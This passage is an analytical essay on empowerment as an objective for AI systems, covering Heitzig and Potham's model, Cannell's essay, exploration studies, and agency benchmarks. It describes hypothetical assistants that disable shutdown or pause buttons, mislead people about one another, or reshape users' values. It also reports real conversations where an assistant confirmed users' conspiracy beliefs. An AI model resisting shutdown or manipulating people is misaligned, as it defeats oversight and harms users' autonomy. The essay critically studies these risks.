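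Whether people could switch it off is less certain. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person has one button that pauses the assistant and another that destroys it, and the assistant can disable either. A working pause button adds 1 bit to her power, but she loses the assistant's help while it is paused. For most settings of the model, the assistant disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it predicts that she will press it too often or estimates that its help is too valuable to interrupt. In their numerical example, the assistant's help raises her power from 90 bits to 100, and it allows pausing if the chance of a pause at each step is below about one in eleven.

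That limit seems far too generous. The proof makes the penalty fall in proportion to a power of the number of bits, whereas the paper's own formula makes it fall exponentially. If $\xi$ and $\eta$ are 1, the formula halves the penalty with every extra bit. Ignoring discounting, an assistant whose help is worth $d$ bits then leaves the pause button working only if the chance $p$ of a pause at each step satisfies

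$$p < \frac{1}{2^d - 1}$$

The limit is one in three if its help is worth 2 bits, one in seven at 3 bits, and about one in a thousand at 10 bits. An assistant that thought it was very useful would hardly ever let anyone pause it, even if it was wrong about that and people had good reason to stop it.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment used a grid world with a robot and one person behind a locked door. The robot counted every open cell as a possible goal for her. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment included only one person, so it didn't test the rule for sharing power.

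Heitzig and Potham also predict, without formal analysis, that the assistant might mislead people about each other. Suppose two neighbours will each save water only if they believe the other is saving it. Telling each that the other has already started could leave both better off, even though it is false. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the assistant when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions.

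The assistant might also gain more power than the people it serves. If it did research and shared its findings, people might be unable to understand some of them. The objective doesn't count the assistant's own power, so it wouldn't penalize this inequality unless people could do less as a result.

### Unequal abilities and power over others

Heitzig and Potham expect resources to be split equally between two people who turn them into power at the same steady rate. But these rates often differ between people. Suppose an assistant has 6 units of money to divide between Carl and Dora. Each unit gives Carl 1 bit of power but gives Dora only half a bit, because she uses a wheelchair in a town with few ramps.

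An assistant that maximized the total bits would give all the money to Carl. With Heitzig and Potham's formula and $\xi = 1$, Dora gets 3.33 units, slightly more than half, but has only 1.67 bits to Carl's 2.67. With $\xi = ¼$, she gets only 1.33 units. With a very high $\xi$, she gets about 4 units, and both have about 2 bits. The axioms don't fix $\xi$, so they don't determine whether Dora's disadvantage gets her more or less than half the money.

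Comparing Carl's and Dora's empowerment also assumes that a bit means the same for both. Suppose Carl's list contains eight goals, while Dora's groups the same outcomes into four. If both can attain every goal on their lists, Carl has 3 bits and Dora has 2. The assistant would treat Dora as less empowered even though they can bring about the same things. Giving everyone the same list would avoid this problem but would ignore differences in what people care about.

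Some people want power over others. If Carl has the only key to Dora's room, he can keep her in or let her out. If his list of goals includes these, they count as much as any others. Dora's loss counts too. With $\xi = 1$, the assistant would not take away her last choice for Carl's benefit alone, but it might if enough other people also gained.

A designer could exclude controlling other people from the list of goals, but that would be a moral decision about which kinds of power are legitimate. Almost everything people do affects someone else, so it would be hard to decide which goals to exclude. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they haven't studied people's ability to affect what others can attain, and call for further work on it.

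### Who counts

The formula adds up penalties for a list of people, and somebody has to decide who is on it. Children are a difficult case. A small child can reliably attain few goals, so the penalty for inequality gives the assistant a reason to help her. But giving her sharp scissors would increase her power only until she hurt herself. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that values future power to withhold such things from anyone it thinks likely to come to harm. Most parents would agree about a small child, but the same reasoning could lead the assistant to stop an adult from climbing a dangerous mountain.

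Future people count for less because the axioms discount later power. At a discount rate of 1% a year, power a century from now has 37% of the weight of power today, and at 5% it has 0.6%.

Each additional person also lowers $P$. One person with 2 bits gives a $P$ of 2 bits, but two people with 2 bits each give only 1. An assistant that could influence how many children people had would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer, unless each child gave others enough power to make up for it. If the assistant stopped counting people when they died, a death could even raise its score. Continuing to count them at 0 bits would avoid this, but the designer would have to specify it. Heitzig and Potham use a fixed population, and acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause difficulties on a large scale.

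Nothing in the formula is specific to humans, so there is also a question of whether animals belong on the list. A caged hen with 0 bits would contribute a penalty of 1, four times that of a farmer with 2 bits, so the assistant might open the cage before it helped the farmer. If the hen were not on the list, her confinement would add no penalty. A program could calculate the hen's individual power as well as the farmer's, but that would not settle whether she should be on the list.

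## Whether human values reduce to empowerment

If most of what people want were a form of empowerment, a designer would have less need to list their goals. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that this is close to the truth. He concludes that a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". Several readers objected in the comments, and Cannell answered most of them.

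### Cannell's argument

Cannell begins with a strong version of instrumental convergence, which he wrote as a formula in the comments:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} V(w_t)\Big)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is how much a person values that state, and $P$ is how much power she has in it. The function $f$ is a planner that looks for the future with the highest total, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the formula is right, the more a person cares about the distant future, the closer the best plan for her values comes to the plan that maximizes her power. Cannell doesn't prove this. The theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues implies only the weaker claim that most rearrangements of an agent's rewards favour the part of the world with more options.

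Cannell next estimates that reproduction lies about 100 billion brain cycles after birth, taking 32 years as the time between them and 100 cycles a second as the brain's fastest rhythm. No brain could plan that far ahead, so evolution gave animals drives that pay off sooner. He thinks most of these drives roughly approximate empowerment. Status brings influence over other people. Curiosity improves an agent's predictions, which it needs in order to control anything. Fun often comes from growing more capable, as in many video games. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the love, empathy and altruism that bind people to their families and allies.

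An advanced AI would presumably learn a model of the world that includes itself and people. Cannell argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could then have nearly the same design. The selfish AI would locate itself in the futures it predicts and maximise its own empowerment, while the altruistic AI would locate people in those futures and maximise theirs.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that this would be so easy. He understands the concept of empowerment but has no idea how one would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and he thinks an AI's concept might also fail in unfamiliar cases. He also doubts that training would reliably produce a wish to help. People who learn that someone is helpless may help, but they may also avoid thinking about that person or stop caring. Cannell replies that designers would build in a formula instead of relying on a learned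 concept. He accepts that connecting the formula to the right part of the AI's model is a fundamental problem, but says a selfish AI would face it too. He also concedes that a selfish AI and one built to empower humans would both begin by gathering power for themselves, so people could hardly tell them apart by their words or actions.

Finally, Cannell argues that empowerment is a safer aim than any fixed list of values because values change. Nobody knows what people will want in a thousand years, but having options should be useful whatever they want. He acknowledges that empowerment favours the long term, so an AI that pursued nothing else would sacrifice present enjoyment. He therefore proposes that the AI learn people's short-term values and use empowerment for the rest, and says this is why the title includes the word "almost".

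### What people do in open-ended games

If Cannell is right about human drives, people should seek empowerment even when nobody rewards them for it. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks et al., 2023) looked for such behaviour among 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. A player starts with earth, water, fire and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. Players tried an average of 158 combinations each, although the game gave them no external reward.

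The researchers measured an element's empowerment by the number of other elements it can help to make. "Human", which a player gets by combining life and clay, leads to 83 others (6.4 bits), while "alien" leads to only one (0 bits). Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it was more empowering, with a regression coefficient of 0.47 compared with 0.04 for simulated random play. They were also more likely to continue playing after making empowering elements (0.41), but successful combinations in themselves were associated with a lower chance of continuing (−0.31). Brändle and colleagues suggest that players like to stop after a success.

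The effect of empowerment disappeared in a version of the game where the elements had no recognisable names, probably because people use their knowledge of the world to guess which elements will be useful, not because they stopped wanting useful ones. A more serious limitation is that players can only make elements. Anyone who wants new elements, for whatever reason, should prefer those that lead to many others. The study therefore shows that people look for options when options serve the only available goal, but it doesn't show that they would choose options over company or rest.

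Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared empowerment with other drives by analysing how artificial agents behaved in three Atari games and *Minecraft*. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with how closely an agent behaved like human players.

| Measure | Overall correlation with similarity to human play | Range across the four games |
|---|---|---|
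| Variety of what the agent saw (entropy) | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.96 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.44 to 0.93 |

Cannell cites this paper as evidence that empowerment and related measures explain human behaviour better than task reward does. The figures support that claim for entropy and information gain, but not for empowerment. Empowerment did better than task reward in two games and worse in the other two. The correlations also concern how humanlike the agents' play was, which is only indirect evidence about what motivates people.

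A later study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), analysed how 26 children aged 8 or older and 24 adults played *Crafter*, a simple game resembling *Minecraft*. Participants could play for up to 20 minutes and saw no score or objective. Those who experienced more varied states, or had higher empowerment, also unlocked more of the game's achievements. Information gain was not significantly linked to achievements. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so people may explore widely at first and later concentrate on control.

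The link between empowerment and achievement partly reflects how the researchers calculated empowerment. They counted only effects that a player had already experienced, and summed empowerment over all the game's states. Making a pickaxe is an achievement that also adds a reliable effect to the player's record, so it raises both figures. The same correlation would therefore appear whether players wanted control or just wanted a pickaxe.

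Some children seemed to play with goals in mind. Among the 10 who talked to themselves often enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as getting meat, unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). Lidayan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the sample was small. They also review earlier studies in which people sought novelty, information or learning progress. This research suggests that empowerment is one of several motives for exploration. None of it tests whether empowerment accounts for what people value in the rest of their lives.

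### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from research such as Deci's puzzle experiment, gives a broader account of human motivation. According to this theory, people have three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness.

Competence, the need to feel effective, comes closest to empowerment. But the feeling depends on how a person gets her influence. Someone who wins a lottery has more options without having become better at anything. A commenter who otherwise agrees with Cannell says that in games, barely winning a very hard challenge is more satisfying than using an item that makes the player invincible. An AI that did all the difficult work could increase people's empowerment while leaving them little to feel competent about.

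Autonomy, in this theory, means acting in a way one endorses, which doesn't require many options. A nun who freely takes vows may act autonomously even though she has given up most of the lives open to her. A student admitted to ten universities may lack autonomy if her parents pressure her into choosing one.

Relatedness is the need to care for others and have them care in return. Other people often increase a person's options, but she doesn't value them only for that. After his wife dies, a man may have more money and more free evenings, so a measure of his options could rise despite his loss. Cannell's exception for love and altruism partly allows for this, but it is a large exception to a theory of human values. If self-determination theory is roughly right, empowerment overlaps with competence, relates to autonomy only indirectly, and leaves out much of relatedness.

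### Why a value evolved and what a person values

Cannell's account of evolution could be correct without showing that people want empowerment. Byrnes points out that it has two possible meanings. One is that people are born wanting empowerment and learn that status, curiosity and fun help them get it. The other is that people are born wanting status and fun for their own sake, and that evolution favoured these desires because they tended to bring empowerment. Byrnes accepts only the second, because people and animals play and explore long before they could know that this will make them more powerful.

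Cannell mostly accepts the second meaning too, although he thinks people also learn directly that some things, such as money, are useful. Accepting it weakens his conclusion considerably. If people want fun for its own sake, an AI that gives them power is giving them something else, even if fun exists only because it once led to power.

In Cannell's account, human values form a tree with reproduction at the root and empowerment as the main branch. The same reasoning about origins would also imply that an AI should maximise people's number of descendants, since that is what their drives evolved to achieve. Cannell doesn't want that, and he accepts that reproduction will probably become much less important once people can live as software. But if people can reject the reproductive purpose for which their desire for power evolved, they can also value fun without treating it as a means to power.

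Suffering shows the gap between empowerment and human values more clearly. A woman with a migraine may be able to do everything she could do without it, only in pain. If a drug would stop the pain but make her drowsy for four hours, an AI that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to withhold it. The AI would have a reason to treat her only to the extent that pain limited what she could do. Cannell's proposal to learn short-term values could correct this, but the reason to relieve her pain would then come from the learned values rather than from empowerment.

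Cannell argues that an empowering AI would keep much of what people enjoy because so much of it involves empowerment. The commenter Charlie Steiner replies that maximising a quality that good things share doesn't usually produce those things. He compares the essay with Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to explain human values by a liking for surprisingly compressible patterns, which can be reproduced from a shorter description than expected. Music is compressible, but an AI that maximised surprising compressibility wouldn't write music, because other patterns would score higher. Similarly, friendship may give people more influence than loneliness does without being the most efficient way to do so.

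### Saving and never spending

Steiner also objects that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful wouldn't care what he wanted to do with his power, and would prefer that he did nothing that used it up. Cannell agrees that empowerment favours saving and investing over spending, but argues that anyone who cares enough about the future would choose the same.

For example, suppose a woman will live forever and gains the same enjoyment each time she doubles her yearly spending. Her best plan is to spend a fraction $1-\gamma$ of her wealth each year, which is 5% if $\gamma$ is 0.95, 1% if it is 0.99, and 0.1% if it is 0.999. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, her plan approaches that of someone who wants only to be rich, as Cannell's formula predicts, but only because the share she spends approaches zero. Most people don't have such long horizons, and it isn't obvious that they should.

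Cannell suggests that designers could set the AI's discount rate to match the person's. He adds that much of what looks like a loss of empowerment is an exchange of one kind for another. A dinner with friends turns money into social influence, and an expensive submarine trip turns it into knowledge and a good story. But he admits that someone who buys an expensive meal and eats it alone is choosing present pleasure over later options.

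Another commenter doubts that anyone could choose a suitable horizon. An AI with a long horizon would never let people spend their money, while one with a short horizon might behave like the *Lunar Lander* copilot that hovered when its bonus for empowerment was too large. Cannell replies that hovering maximises options only in a very short game. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot had years of work ahead, landing safely would give him more options. This is a good answer for landings, which make other things possible, but it doesn't help with activities that people value even though they lead to nothing further, such as watching a sunset.

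### Making people hungrier for power

An AI built to empower a person could change her desires as well as her circumstances. Byrnes imagines that it could either gather resources and give them to her, or brainwash her into wanting more power, so that she gathers more resources for the rest of her life. Both would increase her empowerment, and he doesn't see how the formula would favour the first.

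Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth itself than to turn a person into someone who could create it. This is plausible if the person's only problem is that she earns too little. But if she wants to give her money away, the AI would still have a reason to change her mind, even if it earned more for her.

Steiner fears that an AI maximising empowerment would push an ordinary person and a sadist alike towards wanting power for its own sake. He compares their changing values to rivers running downhill into the same ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source. Cannell answers that the AI would have to preserve their identities, because it can't measure a particular person's empowerment unless that person continues to exist, and that it would also give them power over itself, which they could use to protect their goals.

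Steiner doesn't think this solves the problem, because the AI would treat identity only as a limit on how much it could change someone. It could still make any change that allowed it to count her as the same person. Cannell concedes that, without some protection for identity, an empowering AI would want people to sacrifice constantly for the long term and might want to make them more patient. He argues that any changes to people's minds would probably be in their long-term interest. But this assumes that their long-term interest is empowerment, which Steiner disputes.

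### Giving up options on purpose

People sometimes want fewer options. One commenter's example is environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree during a protest. Promises also reduce options. A grandmother who could spend each Saturday in any of eight ways has 3 bits of choice, and if she promises to spend every Saturday with her grandson, she has none. Cannell could reply that keeping promises earns trust, which increases her influence in other ways. That is often true, but she may also keep a promise to a dying friend that nobody else knows about.

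Retirement can also close off options without opening new ones. A surgeon who could already garden whenever she liked may give up her licence because she wants to stop thinking of herself as a surgeon. An AI that maximised her empowerment would advise her to keep it.

The hardest case is a person who wants to die. A commenter called JenniferRM imagines deciding, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, that she has had enough. Cannell says an AI devoted to her empowerment would not want her to give up, though by then she might be powerful enough to disregard its wishes. She answers that if she has to overpower it or negotiate with it, people still need an AI that accepts correction. Cannell's essay had suggested they wouldn't need such an AI if empowerment were the right goal.

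In a later reply, Cannell argues that any AI that properly served human values would prevent suicide. He imagines a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a tumour in his brain. Bob would have wanted somebody to prevent this, and even once suicidal he would probably accept a cure. The argument is persuasive when an illness causes the wish to die and treatment can relieve it, but it doesn't settle the case of someone who is already dying and whose suffering no treatment relieves. Another commenter notes that several countries allow euthanasia, and considers it the moral choice in some situations. People disagree deeply about such cases, but an AI that maximised a person's empowerment would always try to keep them alive, because a dead person has no empowerment.

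### Mistakes that more power makes worse

People may also want less power because they don't trust themselves with it. One commenter on Cannell's essay points out that someone might want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo, or might fear that power would corrupt her values. The commenter also imagines an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Like the panel of seven switches, the box would give her great influence but no useful way to pursue what she wants. Cannell doesn't reply to this comment in the discussion.

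Adding one key to a writer's 64-key keyboard raises her empowerment over the next press from 6 bits to 6.02. Suppose the new key permanently erases her work. If she types 10,000 characters a day and hits that key by mistake once in every 100,000 presses, she will lose her work about every ten days. Her empowerment still rises because it is calculated as if she pressed only the keys she meant to. A designer could include her mistakes, as Heitzig and Potham do in their measure of individual power, but the AI would then have to predict her behaviour as well as her options.

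### Six kinds of support for agency

Researchers who study today's assistants often divide support for human agency into several behaviours instead of using one measure. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. They tested 25 language models on six behaviours, with 500 questions per behaviour. One language model wrote the questions, and another scored each answer, deducting points for particular faults. The table gives the average score across all the models.

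| Behaviour | What a high-scoring assistant does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helps the user follow her own unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves major life choices to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
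| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or similar companion | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

The test of value manipulation is directly relevant to Steiner's objection. A simulated user with an unusual value, such as a strong preference for palindromes, must choose between it and a conventional benefit such as money. An assistant loses points for steering her towards the money. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would usually do so, because money gives her more options than a palindrome does.

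Models that did well on one behaviour often did badly on another. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user (59.5%), but they had the lowest average for avoiding value manipulation (25.1%). Newer models didn't always do better. Four of the latest models tested scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But on maintaining social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and its later Claude 4 Sonnet only 12.7%. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so these scores don't cover assistants released in 2026.

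The scores also depend on contested judgments about what agency requires. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate a sample of the answers. The scoring model agreed moderately with their average rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), while individual raters agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). The researchers advise against treating the benchmark as a score to maximise. Its questions were artificial, and each allowed only one reply, so the benchmark can't measure how people's agency changes as they use an assistant.

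### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They define a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition doesn't count how many options she has, so even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense.

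The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a conversation seldom reveals a person's real values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations on a scale from none to severe, and in a validation test more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product with its own model.

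About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages in full and told users when to send them.

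The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that the assistant had written, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never tell it.

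Empowerment measured as channel capacity would miss the problem with these messages. A man who sends the assistant's words could have written his own, so his options haven't changed. His effective empowerment over the message would fall because the assistant chose the words, but it would also fall if the assistant formatted his footnotes. The two cases differ because he cares whether a love letter is his own and probably doesn't care about the footnotes. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction about skills. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS hasn't necessarily been disempowered, but losing the ability to judge what matters to her would be a real loss.

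Their study also raises a difficulty for Cannell's plan to learn short-term values separately. Among a different set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. An assistant that learned short-term values from these ratings might learn to confirm people's suspicions and write their love letters for them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may really want to hand over such decisions, but a rating given at the end of a conversation can't distinguish them from users who will later wish they had decided for themselves.
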